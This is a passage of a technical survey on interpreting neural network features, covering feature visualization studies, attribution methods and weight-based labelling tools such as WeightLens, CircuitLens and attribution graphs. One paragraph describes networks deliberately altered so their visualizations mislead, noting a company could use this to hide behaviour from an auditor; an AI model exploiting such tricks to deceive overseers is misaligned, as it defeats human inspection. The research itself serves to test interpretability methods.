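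This structure suggests that the neurons help to detect the edges of objects. Ding and colleagues filled the outlines of birds and their backgrounds with different stripes and ran the pictures through their model. For 99.1% of the neurons, the most activating picture contained a boundary between two regions, whereas most simulated classical cells preferred a single set of stripes. Traditional experiments filled the screen with one grating at a time, so they contained no boundaries between regions. The single best image also didn't show which part of it could vary, although it came from a good model and activated the neuron strongly in the animal.

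### Whether the pictures help people

An image can activate a unit strongly without showing a person what the unit does. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with units from the middle layers of Inception V1, an image classifier. Participants saw synthetic or natural images that activate a unit most and least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with natural ones. With natural images, they were also more confident, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. Experts did no better than beginners. When participants saw just one example, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for natural ones.

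The task was easy because one photograph came from the unit's highest activations and the other from its lowest. It also suited natural examples, because if the top photographs all show dogs on grass, a participant can choose the new photograph of a dog on grass without knowing whether the dog or the grass matters.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore designed a test that depended on knowing what caused a unit to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activated the unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. If synthetic images isolate causes, they should have a clear advantage on this test.

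| Examples shown | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 82% | 67% |
| Natural | 92% | 67% |
| None | close to 50% | 60% |

Synthetic images had no advantage over natural ones. A mixture of the two also gave 67%, and natural images blurred everywhere except at the most important patch gave 66%. Two of the researchers took the test and scored 69% with synthetic examples and 73% with natural ones. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden would have scored about 63%, so none of the examples improved accuracy much.

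The squares were fairly large, and a more precise intervention might have given a different result. Some units were also much easier to predict than others. But both studies used the visualization method that Olah and colleagues developed, and the second tested the main advantage they proposed for it. The evidence so far is against relying on people to identify a cause from such pictures.

### Changes that people can't see

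If changing each of a photograph's 150,528 pixel values by 0.01 can raise a unit's activation by 15, an attacker can add that pattern of changes to a picture of a dog and leave it looking the same. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Many real networks are similarly fragile, although they are not simple weighted sums. *Possible research directions to improve the mechanistic explanation of neural networks* cites a study in which changing one pixel fooled a classifier on 68% of the images in a standard test set.

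Adversarial inputs are a problem for any label in words. If a unit fires on one picture of a dog but not on another that looks identical, the label "dog" is wrong about one of them, as is any other description of what a person can see. Checking the top-activating photographs would not reveal the error, because ordinary photographs rarely contain the pattern that causes it.

In 2022 Chong Guo and colleagues designed small image changes to disrupt neurons in the macaque's inferotemporal cortex. They found the neurons about as sensitive as units in artificial networks trained to resist such attacks. Single neurons can therefore be sensitive to small changes even though the animal's vision as a whole seems stable. Likewise, a label for one unit may be fragile even when the whole system is robust.

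Conversely, two inputs that seem completely different to a person can produce the same activations. In 2023 Jenelle Feather and colleagues built such inputs, called model metamers, for networks that process images or sounds. They started from noise and adjusted it until the activations in a chosen layer matched those for a natural image or sound. Metamers from late layers were often unrecognizable to people and to other networks. Training the networks to resist adversarial changes made the metamers easier for people to recognize, but people still recognized them less often than the networks did.

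Metamers matter here because their activations are ordinary rather than extreme. A feature computed from the matched layer would fire about as strongly on the noise as on the original photograph. A "dog" label might therefore hold for every photograph in a dataset and still fail on an input that no person would connect with dogs.

### Visualizations unrelated to normal behavior

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked how far a unit's visualization can depart from its behavior on natural images. They call a visualization method unreliable if two units can have the same visualization but behave differently. For example, one unit might have an activation of 1 for dogs and another an activation of 1 for cars, while both reach 10 for the same strange pattern. Activation maximization would produce that pattern for both units.

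They then built networks with this property. In one, they added a small classifier that distinguishes natural images from images under optimization, and used it to switch each unit between two behaviors. A unit could respond to feathers in photographs while its visualization showed a donut, or even the Mona Lisa. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they added components that stay inactive on natural images and respond only to the much stronger patterns that optimization produces. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly the same visualization, with no change in accuracy.

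Both demonstrations required deliberately altering the network. Geirhos and colleagues say such tampering may rarely be plausible, though a company could in principle use it to hide something from an auditor. Their check on unaltered networks is more relevant to ordinary labelling. If a visualization of a "cat" unit shows what the unit responds to in photographs, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They found that the network processes visualizations largely along different paths from photographs.

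Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the method is guaranteed to be reliable only for a very small set of functions, so a researcher must already know a lot about a network before trusting its visualizations. The researcher can't tell from a picture alone whether it is misleading. This doesn't mean that visualizations are usually wrong, and Geirhos and colleagues still consider them useful.

### From the strongest input to ordinary ones

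If an optimized input produces a high response when tested on the real network or neuron, it is sufficient to drive that response. This can refute a label. For example, a V1 neuron that responds strongly to corners and checkerboards isn't only a detector of stripes, however rare those patterns may be.

An optimized image is much weaker evidence about a neuron's ordinary responses. In Walker and colleagues' model, only 1.6% of natural images produced a response more than half as strong as the optimized image did, so nearly everything the mouse sees produces responses in a range that the optimized image doesn't describe. When the team used the optimized images as simple filters, they predicted the neurons' responses less well than the linear receptive fields did, even though the images drove the neurons more strongly.

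Ponce and colleagues found that a neuron's evolved image helped predict which photographs it would respond to. They used an artificial network to find photographs that were similar to the evolved image, moderately different or very different. The similar photographs produced the strongest responses, though still weaker than the evolved image itself. When the position, size and rotation of the images changed, the ranking of images by the neuron's response stayed more consistent for natural images than for evolved ones. An experiment with evolved images alone would therefore have made the neurons seem less tolerant of such changes than they are.

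An extreme input is therefore a better guide to ordinary inputs when they come closer to it, and researchers can measure how close they come. Ding and colleagues searched 41 million pieces of natural images and found that 0.006% reached 85% of the maximum predicted response. Those few closely resembled the optimized images, so the optimized images seem to exaggerate something the neurons respond to in natural scenes. For BERT, the best real words reached about 3% of the maximum, and the optimized inputs hardly resembled any word. A label based on those inputs would describe a part of the neuron's range that ordinary text may never reach.

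## Finding which parts of an input cause a feature to fire

Neither a top-activating excerpt nor an optimized input shows which of its parts the feature depends on. In many cases the cause is somewhere other than the token where the feature fires, even though that token is the obvious guess and labelling methods usually mark it for the explainer.

Attention lets a feature fire at one token because of a word much earlier in the text. At each position, an attention head gives a weight to every position it can see and adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. After the first layer, the vector that a feature reads at one token therefore contains information from other tokens.

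*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B. In a passage about climate change and city planning, an autoencoder feature fires on "environmental" with an activation of 7.47. By the paper's calculation, the word "climate", 21 tokens earlier, contributes 9.44 to this activation, and "environmental" itself contributes −0.66. Neuronpedia labels the feature "climate change and its associated impacts", which fits the cause, but someone who saw only the dozen words around "environmental" could not have identified that cause.

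### Four ways to divide an activation among the words

Suppose a language model reads "He knowingly sold fake tickets", with one token per word, and a feature fires on "tickets". An explainer that sees this word marked might label the feature "event tickets". In this invented example, an attention head brings information from all five words to the position of "tickets". The words contribute 0, 5, 0, 8 and 1 to the feature, which has a threshold of 7:

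a = ReLU(0 + 5 + 0 + 8 + 1 − 7) = 7

A researcher who doesn't know these contributions can estimate them in several ways. The most direct is to delete one part of the input, run the model again and measure the change:

effect of part i = a(x) − a(x without i)

We assume for simplicity that deleting a word doesn't change the attention weights. Without "fake", the sum falls below the threshold and the activation is 0, so the effect of "fake" is 7. Without "knowingly", the activation is 2, so the effect is 5. A researcher can also replace the word instead of deleting it.

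The only internal value this method needs from the network is the feature's activation, but it takes one extra run of the model per part, so a 128-token excerpt needs 128 extra runs. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as prohibitive for large models. But the same runs show the effect on every feature in the model, while the other methods need a separate calculation for each feature.

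*Input times gradient* is much cheaper for a single feature:

score of part i = xᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the vector for token i, and ∂a/∂xᵢ is the gradient of the activation with respect to it. Shrinking the vector for "fake" by 1% lowers the activation by 0.08, so the token's score is 8. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give the scores for all the tokens.

The method's weakness is that it extrapolates from tiny changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although increasing x from 0 raised the output to 1.

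Their solution, *integrated gradients*, is to average the gradient along the way from a baseline x′ to the input x. The baseline represents the absence of any input, and is often a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros:

score of part i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂a(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the ticket sentence fades in. The feature stays at zero until the words reach half strength, because 14 × 0.5 = 7. The gradient is therefore zero for the first half of the path, so each word gets half its input-times-gradient score. The scores always add up to a(x) − a(x′), which is 7 here. In practice, the method takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

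*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, starts from the activation and divides it among the units in the layer below in proportion to their contributions. It then repeats this for each earlier layer until it reaches the input:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the share that unit j has already received, and zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j. "Fake" supplied 8 of the 14, so it gets 7 × 8/14 = 4. Most versions add a small number to the denominator so that it can't be zero. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) explains that a program can calculate LRP as input times a modified gradient in a single backward pass.

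| Method | He | knowingly | sold | fake | tickets | Total | Extra work for n tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 13 | n forward runs |
| Input times gradient | 0 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 14 | 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 7 | 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
| LRP | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 7 | 1 backward pass |

All four methods give "fake" the most credit and "tickets" very little, so an explainer given these scores would be more likely to write "fraud" than "event tickets". The last two methods give identical scores only because the example is so simple.

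### An image feature that fires on the floor

Nobody knows the true contributions in a real network, so researchers usually test a ranking of input parts by measuring how the activation changes as they restore or remove the parts. An insertion test starts from a blank input and restores the parts in order of rank, while a deletion test removes them in that order. With a good ranking, the activation rises quickly during insertion and falls quickly during deletion. In the ticket sentence, restoring "fake" and then "knowingly" brings the activation to 1 and then 6. If "tickets" is ranked first because the feature fires there, restoring it leaves the activation at 0.

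In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) ran insertion tests on CLIP ViT-L/14, an image model that splits a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer on 500 million patches from ImageNet. Their method, CaFE (Causal Feature Explanation), traces a feature's activation back to the patches, usually with a version of LRP adapted to attention.

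Han and colleagues describe a feature they call "despair", which fires most strongly on a patch of floor in the background of a picture. The attribution points to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They report that the feature fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face, so a person who looked only at the patch with the highest activation would not see what makes it fire.

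In the insertion tests, adding patches in order of attribution restored the activation faster than adding them in order of how strongly the feature fired on them. Attribution gave a small gain even for features that fired at the same place as their cause. LRP did best among the attribution methods tested, which also included integrated gradients and plain gradients.

The same team is more cautious in a follow-up, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026). They changed "Causal" in the method's name to "Concept-Anchored". They call the insertion test a proxy for whether the chosen patches are sufficient, and write that attribution "generally outperforms" activation ranking. Their caution is justified, because a few patches on a blank canvas may activate a feature even if the feature depends on other things in a complete picture.

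Their new examples are still good evidence for the method. One feature fires at seemingly arbitrary places, but the attributions point to three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third, so they label it "three". Attribution is also useful for the class token, an extra vector that summarizes the whole image. Because this token has no location in the image, its features have no top-activating patch to look at, but a researcher can still trace their activations back to patches.

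To estimate how common such features are, Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and flagged those whose strongest patches didn't match the attribution. The few they found before layer 9 were all features of the class token. The share of flagged features peaked at about 14% in layer 22.

This figure is rough. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the judgments are subjective, and even in a random sample, 14 features out of 100 would be compatible with a true share of roughly 8% to 22%. The first 100 features probably aren't a random sample, because the team used "Matryoshka" autoencoders, whose training encourages the first features to represent more general concepts than the later ones.

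### How far back the causes lie in text

Arora and colleagues applied a version of input times gradient to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 128-token excerpts from 1,000 web documents. They found that the eight nearest tokens explained a neuron's firing well only in the first three layers.

The locality figures left out the marker that opens every text. In later layers, most of the attribution went to this marker, perhaps because attention heads put weight on it when no other token is useful. The figures for those layers therefore describe less than half of the total attribution, although the omitted part would be hard to use in a label because every text has the marker.

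Hong and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the distinction matters, because they removed words and measured the result. They put a false statement before a question and trained a classifier to find a direction in the model's activity that indicates untruthful text. They then removed either the tokens on which this direction was active or the same number of tokens that attribution identified as responsible for that activity.

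Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 61% of the questions in one dataset correctly without the false statement and 3% with it. Removing the tokens where the direction was active raised accuracy to 16%, while removing the tokens chosen by attribution raised it to 59%. Attribution did better in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The direction came from a classifier rather than a sparse autoencoder, but it's the same kind of object as a "deception" feature.

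### Writing labels from attribution profiles

Arora and colleagues built ADAG to write labels from causes and effects instead of activations. For each feature on each prompt, it calculates an attribution profile, which consists of two lists of numbers:

input attribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

output contribution to word j = m · ∂yⱼ/∂m

Here m is the feature's activation and yⱼ is the model's score for word j as the next token. The first list shows which tokens made the feature fire, and the second shows which next words the feature made more or less likely. Keeping the lists separate avoids a label that mixes causes with effects.

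ADAG changes how the gradients are ordinarily computed. It treats each nonlinear function as multiplication by a constant, equal to the function's effect on that particular input. It also ignores the influence of tokens on the attention weights, and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities together. Without the halving, each factor would count for the whole product, so the contributions to 2 × 3 = 6 would total 12. With these changes, the contributions add up to the quantity they explain.

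ADAG then groups neurons whose two lists are similar and averages the lists within each group. It highlights the tokens with the highest attributions and gives the prompts to an explainer model, which writes an input label. It then scores the label by simulation, using attributions instead of activations. Another model labels the output contributions in a similar way. ADAG keeps the highest-scoring label of each kind and has a third model write a summary.

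Arora and colleagues tested this on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For eight groups of neurons that researchers had earlier selected by hand, ADAG's input labels scored 0.77 on average, compared with 0.78 for an expert's. Its output labels scored 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the expert's. The automatic labels had an advantage in these comparisons, because ADAG could write 20 candidates for each group and keep the highest-scoring one.

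The labels for automatically formed groups vary in quality. One input label is the word "capital", which is clear and easy to check. Another mentions "Rapids" in connection with New York City, although the group seems to concern Cedar Rapids, Iowa. The team also used ADAG to study prompts that lead the model to give harmful medical advice.

### Where attributions are unreliable

Both ADAG and Hong and colleagues' method hold the attention weights fixed, which can hide real causes. The weights at each position add up to 1, so deleting one token leaves more attention for the others. Suppose "He" receives 20% of the attention from "tickets" but contributes nothing to the feature directly. Deleting it raises the other weights by a quarter, so the sum goes from 14 to 17.5 and the activation from 7 to 10.5. A full rerun therefore gives "He" an effect of −3.5, but with fixed attention its score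 is 0. The scores also omit a word's effect on which tokens a head attends to.

Assigning credit to the attention weights doesn't necessarily give better results. A study by You and colleagues compared two versions of LRP on BERT, using movie reviews. The version that holds attention fixed agreed better with deletion scores than the version that assigns credit to the attention weights, especially in the middle and later layers. The version that assigns credit to the weights had done better on insertion and deletion tests in earlier work. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compared both versions on 60 language model failures and found that they performed about equally well, while plain gradients did worse.

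LRP's scores can also depend on the order in which a network does a calculation, even when the order doesn't change the result. In an example from You et al., LRP splits the credit for the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 equally at each multiplication. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the three numbers receive 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one of the numbers to zero lowers the product by 24, so a deletion test would give all three the same score.

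The choice of baseline also affects the result. With integrated gradients and a black baseline image, a black pixel always scores zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, so black fur scores zero even if the feature fires on black cats. When a researcher replaces words, the choice of replacement matters in the same way. If "cheap" replaces "fake" and contributes 3, the activation falls from 7 to 2, so "fake" has an effect of 5 and ties with "knowingly". Comparing "fake" with no word and comparing it with "cheap" are both valid, but they measure different effects. If a feature fires because something is missing from the input, no part of the input is the cause.

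Gradients can also be inaccurate for sparse autoencoder features. In a common type of sparse autoencoder, only the k features with the highest scores at a position can be active, and the rest are set to zero. A small change in the input can push a feature across this cutoff and make its activation jump, which a gradient taken before the change doesn't reflect. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) switched off single features in a small language model and used gradients to predict the changes in the next layer's features. The median error was 74% of the size of the true change. Reapplying the cutoff after the predicted change lowered it to 12%. Li changed earlier features rather than words, but deleting a word can also push a feature across the cutoff.

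With so many choices, methods can give different results for even a simple sentence. Hong and colleagues compared several methods on "The capital of France is", with "Paris" as the answer to explain. Their own method gave 52% of the credit to "capital" and 30% to "France". Integrated gradients gave 84% to "capital" and none to "France", although replacing "France" with "Italy" would surely change the answer. Methods based on attention weights gave nearly equal credit to all five words.

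Testing the rankings doesn't always settle such disagreements. Deleting most of a sentence produces text unlike anything in the training data, so the activation may change simply because the input is strange. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a dilemma, because gradients avoid this problem but measure sensitivity to changes much smaller than removing a word.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much tests of attributions depend on the way tokens are removed. They kept the 20% of tokens that an attribution ranked highest and checked whether these preserved the model's answer better than random tokens did. For Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the highest-ranked tokens beat random ones 86% of the time when the researchers deleted the rest of the text, and 43% of the time when they replaced it with words from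 other examples. With deletion, the attributions did worse than random tokens in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method. Most of these were gradient attributions, which often favored function words at the start of the sentence.

In the three models Basu and Chakraborty checked, attributions that agreed with the words people considered important were no more likely to pass the test. Although they studied models' answers rather than features, the finding bears directly on labels. The spilled pills seem a convincing cause of the "despair" feature firing partly because they fit the label, but fitting the label isn't evidence that the attribution is correct. A better check would be to remove the pills from the picture, leave the frowning face, and see whether the feature still fires.

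Even an accurate attribution applies to only one input, so someone has to work out what the causes on different inputs have in common. Averaging scores over many inputs helps only if the inputs are varied enough. ADAG's groups for the Dallas question come from prompts about state capitals, so a label like "Dallas Texas" may not describe what those neurons respond to in other text.

Researchers must choose inputs before calculating attributions, and they often choose the top-activating ones, as in ADAG's locality measurements and many of the CaFE examples. Attribution can then correct a mistake about which word or patch mattered, but it won't reveal a second cause that appears only at weaker activations unless researchers sample those too.

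## Reading a feature from its upstream weights and features

Attributions to words depend on which inputs a researcher chooses. A network's weights are the same for every input, so in principle a researcher could use them to find everything that can make a feature fire, including causes that don't appear in any sampled text.

### The connection between two features

Transcoders make this practical because they replace the MLP layers, which are hard to trace through, with features that read from the residual stream and add to it. Let eⱼ be the encoder vector of a later feature j, bⱼ a constant, and x the residual stream at one token. The feature's activation is:

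aⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ · x + bⱼ)

The residual stream is a sum, and an earlier transcoder feature i adds its decoder vector dᵢ to that sum, multiplied by its own activation aᵢ. Its contribution to the total inside the ReLU is therefore:

contribution of i to j = aᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Only aᵢ depends on the input. The dot product is a fixed weight between the two features, which a researcher can calculate without running the model on any text. Dunefsky and colleagues derived this formula in June 2024. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had described a similar approach a month earlier. Ordinary sparse autoencoders don't give a fixed weight between a feature before an MLP and one after it, because the path between them runs through the MLP's neurons, whose effect changes from one input to the next.

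Attention heads add contributions from earlier tokens. If a head at the current token gives attention weight A to an earlier token s, whose vector is xₛ, then:

contribution of s to j = A × (W xₛ · eⱼ)

W is a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies from one position to another. Both A and xₛ depend on the input.

In a deep model, a signal may pass through several heads on its way to a feature, and the model also rescales the residual stream before each layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, combine all these routes in a single matrix J, called a Jacobian:

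contribution of i to j = aᵢ × (dᵢ · J eⱼ)

They calculate J for one input and hold the attention weights and the rescaling fixed at their values on that input. The result is more complete, but the term in brackets now also varies with the input.

### An inhibitor that the top examples hide

Suppose a "deception" feature has a threshold of 2 (so b is −2) and receives signals from three earlier features. The numbers are invented.

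| Earlier feature | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| What a person knows | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fiction | 2 | −0.6 | −1.2 |

The contributions add up to 3.7, so the activation is 1.7. If the same passage came from a news report and the fiction feature were inactive, the activation would be 2.9. The excerpts with the highest activations will therefore tend to be nonfiction, and an explainer given only those excerpts can't infer that fiction lowers the activation.

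Sampling weaker activations might not help either. With the fiction feature at 7, the total would be 0.7, below the threshold, so the passage would not appear in any sample of activating text. The weight of −0.6 would still be visible, and it suggests a narrower label, such as "deception outside fiction".

### Labelling features without seeing the text

To test this approach, Dunefsky and colleagues picked nine random features from the ninth layer of GPT-2 small and tried to work out what each one responded to without reading any text that activated it. They could use any information from the weights and see which earlier features contributed on a given input.

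One way to read a feature from its upstream weights is to compute its *de-embedding*, which is the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the embedding (the initial vector) of every token in the vocabulary. For one first-layer feature, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Eastern European surnames.

In the case the researchers describe most fully, the feature had an activation of 11.91 on a token they couldn't see. Two of the strongest contributors at that token were first-layer features whose de-embeddings were semicolons. Attention heads added contributions from a feature for years such as 1973, one token earlier, and from an opening parenthesis, six tokens earlier. Another contribution came from a feature two tokens earlier. Its largest weights were from first-layer features for Eastern European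 and English surnames, so it seemed to respond to surnames in general. The researchers guessed that the feature they were studying fires on semicolons in citations. They then looked at the text and found that the token was the semicolon in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

This is an impressive result, although the test was not fully blind. First-layer features often respond to a single token, so knowing which of them were active nearly reveals the text. In six of the studies, the researchers therefore also banned information about which first-layer features were active. They still started from top-activating inputs, and a few case studies aren't enough to establish how often the method works.

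### WeightLens

Golimblevskaia and colleagues automated the weight-based part of this procedure. Their method, WeightLens, needs neither a dataset nor an explainer model. It starts with the de-embedding and keeps tokens whose scores are at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the average, depending on the model. It then finds earlier features with unusually large weights to the feature and adds the tokens in their labels as candidates. Finally, it runs the model on each candidate token alone and keeps only those that activate the feature. It can also add the output tokens that the feature most promotes.

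WeightLens labels features from the first layer to the last, so each label can draw on earlier labels that passed the same check. It found a valid label for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Coverage in Gemma was lowest in the middle layers, where most features depend on context and no single token is enough to activate them.

The table shows scores on the four FADE measures, averaged over ten layers of Gemma-2-2B. MaxAct* is a standard method that gives an explainer 15 excerpts drawn from the 1,000 with the highest activations.

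| Measure | WeightLens | Neuronpedia labels | MaxAct* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Responsiveness | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Purity | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A list of tokens is easy to turn into text that activates the feature, which helps explain the higher clarity. The lower purity means that strong activations more often fall outside the label. For example, one feature fires on Python plotting code and on the word "receptor". WeightLens found "receptor" and a large weight from an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted", but the check removed those two words because they don't activate the later feature by themselves. The resulting label was correct but omitted plotting code, the feature's main use.

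The comparison presumably covers only features that WeightLens could label, which are the easier ones. Labels from top-activating inputs also scored poorly on the features that WeightLens could not label.

Faithfulness, which concerns the feature's effect on the output, was close to zero for every method. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that a single transcoder feature rarely has a large effect because the model has other ways to produce the same output. Labels based on better evidence about upstream causes still did not predict the feature's effects.

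### CircuitLens and features with several circuits

The same team built CircuitLens for features that depend on context. It samples 100 activating inputs per feature and calculates how much each earlier token contributes through each attention head. To show the explainer which words matter, it then hides everything except the activating token and the strongest contributors. One feature in layer 12 fires on names and nouns with no obvious theme. The contributing words include "the", "this", "former" and "latter", which suggests that the feature responds to references to something specific, often something already mentioned.

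CircuitLens also groups the inputs by what caused the feature to fire. For each input, it lists the earlier features and attention heads that contributed strongly. It measures the similarity of two lists by dividing the number of items they share by the number of distinct items across the two. For example, the lists A, B, C and B, C, D share two of four distinct items, so their similarity is 0.5. Inputs with similar lists form a cluster. The explainer labels each cluster separately and then combines the labels.

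One feature in layer 21 had three clusters of inputs. The first involved body parts, and the contributing features included ones for arms and joints. In this cluster, the feature often fired on words such as "and" or "the", so its activations alone gave little indication of the subject. The second cluster contained hyphenated expressions such as "by-the-book". The third contained medical text, with contributions from features for abbreviations.

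On average, the method found 1.05 clusters per feature in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. These numbers depend on the clustering settings and are not counts of separate meanings. With the usual settings, the method split a feature for colors into clusters for white clothing and green or black containers, with a gray mouse left over. Looser settings put them all in one cluster, which gave a better label.

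The next table averages results over the same ten layers. It covers a different set of features in some layers, so its MaxAct* scores don't match those above.

| Method | Excerpts | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct* | Top, from 2.3 billion tokens | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| CircuitLens | Top, from 2.3 billion tokens | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| CircuitLens | Whole range, from 24 million tokens | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
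| CircuitLens with WeightLens | Whole range, from 24 million tokens | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

The first two rows test upstream evidence most fairly because both methods used the same data. Information about causes clearly improved the labels, but CircuitLens did best when it started from top-activating inputs. With the smaller sample, its clarity was no higher than MaxAct*'s, and its responsiveness and purity were much lower. The experiment changed the amount of text and the range of activations together, so it's unclear which mattered more. In either case, upstream causes were most useful when added to a large collection of activating text.

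CircuitLens is also slow. The input analysis took about 8 GPU-hours for 1,000 features, or 8,000 GPU-hours for a million at that rate.

### Attribution graphs

To trace causes through a whole model, Ameisen and colleagues trained *cross-layer transcoders* for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible next words. Each connection has a number calculated with the Jacobian formula. A full graph can have millions of connections, so they removed the nodes with little influence on the output. The removal usually left about a tenth of the nodes and lowered the share of the behavior that the graph explained by about 20%.

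A graph can correct a label by showing what a feature contributes on a particular prompt. When the 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one of the features that carry information about Jordan is a feature that fires even more strongly on the word "synergy" in other text. An explainer given only that feature's strongest excerpts would probably produce a label unrelated to basketball.

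Addition is a better test because the researchers could run all 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature fired. They had first thought, from text excerpts, that one feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku represented sums ending in 5, because such sums came next in the text. When they ran the full set of problems, they saw that it fires when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

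The connections also limit which labels are possible. If a feature gets its input directly from the two numbers, the total inside its ReLU is u(first number) + v(second number) − threshold. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 then have the same sum as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire on at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So the label "the sum is 5" can't be right for such a feature, however well it fits a list of excerpts. Detecting a particular sum takes an intermediate step, which features like "6 plus 9" provide.

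The graphs show only active features by default, so they can omit inhibition. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that turn off when the model recognizes a name. A graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan would not include these features, so the researchers had to compare that prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" to find them.

### Large weights that do nothing

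Reading the weights directly would be more general than using an attribution graph, which describes one prompt. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that their group studied individual prompts mainly to avoid interference, a problem with the weights.

Superposition causes interference because the vectors of different features are only roughly at right angles. In a space with 2,500 dimensions, the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 is typically about 0.02. Among a million unrelated features, about 6,000 would have a weight above 0.05 to any given feature by chance. If the feature's real causes had weights of 0.05, the weights alone wouldn't distinguish them from these. The vectors in a trained model aren't random, but interference still occurs. Ameisen and colleagues checked pairs of features on about 150 million tokens and found that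 many of the largest positive weights connected features that never fired together.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B that fires on the word "all". The tokens with the largest weights to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of them activates it. Its real causes are the embedding of "all" and a feature in layer 18 that also responds to "all". WeightLens can find the layer 18 feature only because it checks earlier features as well as tokens.

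Ameisen and colleagues' remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how active the earlier feature is when the later one fires:

adjusted weight = (dᵢ · eⱼ) × avg[aᵢaⱼ] / avg[aⱼ]

The averages are over a large body of text. If an unrelated feature has a weight of 0.10 but never fires with the "deception" feature, its adjusted weight is 0. A real cause with a weight of 0.05 and a typical activation of 4 when "deception" fires has an adjusted weight of 0.20. For a feature that promotes the names of games, this adjustment moved many unrelated connections down the ranking.

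But the adjusted weight again depends on the choice of text, which reading the weights was supposed to avoid. Some connections with tiny weights rank highly because the two features often fire together, so a highly ranked feature may only accompany the cause. The method also handles inhibitors badly. If the fiction feature always silenced the "deception" feature, the two would never fire together, and the adjusted weight of their connection would be 0.

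In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters and wrote out about 331 million weights between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. To find out whether a weight was useful, they removed it and measured whether the model's predictions got worse. The largest weight from the token "IN" to an output promoted "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training text, so this weight could only make predictions worse.

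They also ranked the weights by how much each one affected the model's output. Removing the lowest 70% raised the average error by only about 0.01, compared with an error of 3.3 at the end of training. However, almost half of a random sample of weights helped the model on average, if only slightly. Even a tiny model therefore has tens of millions of helpful weights, too many for anyone to read.

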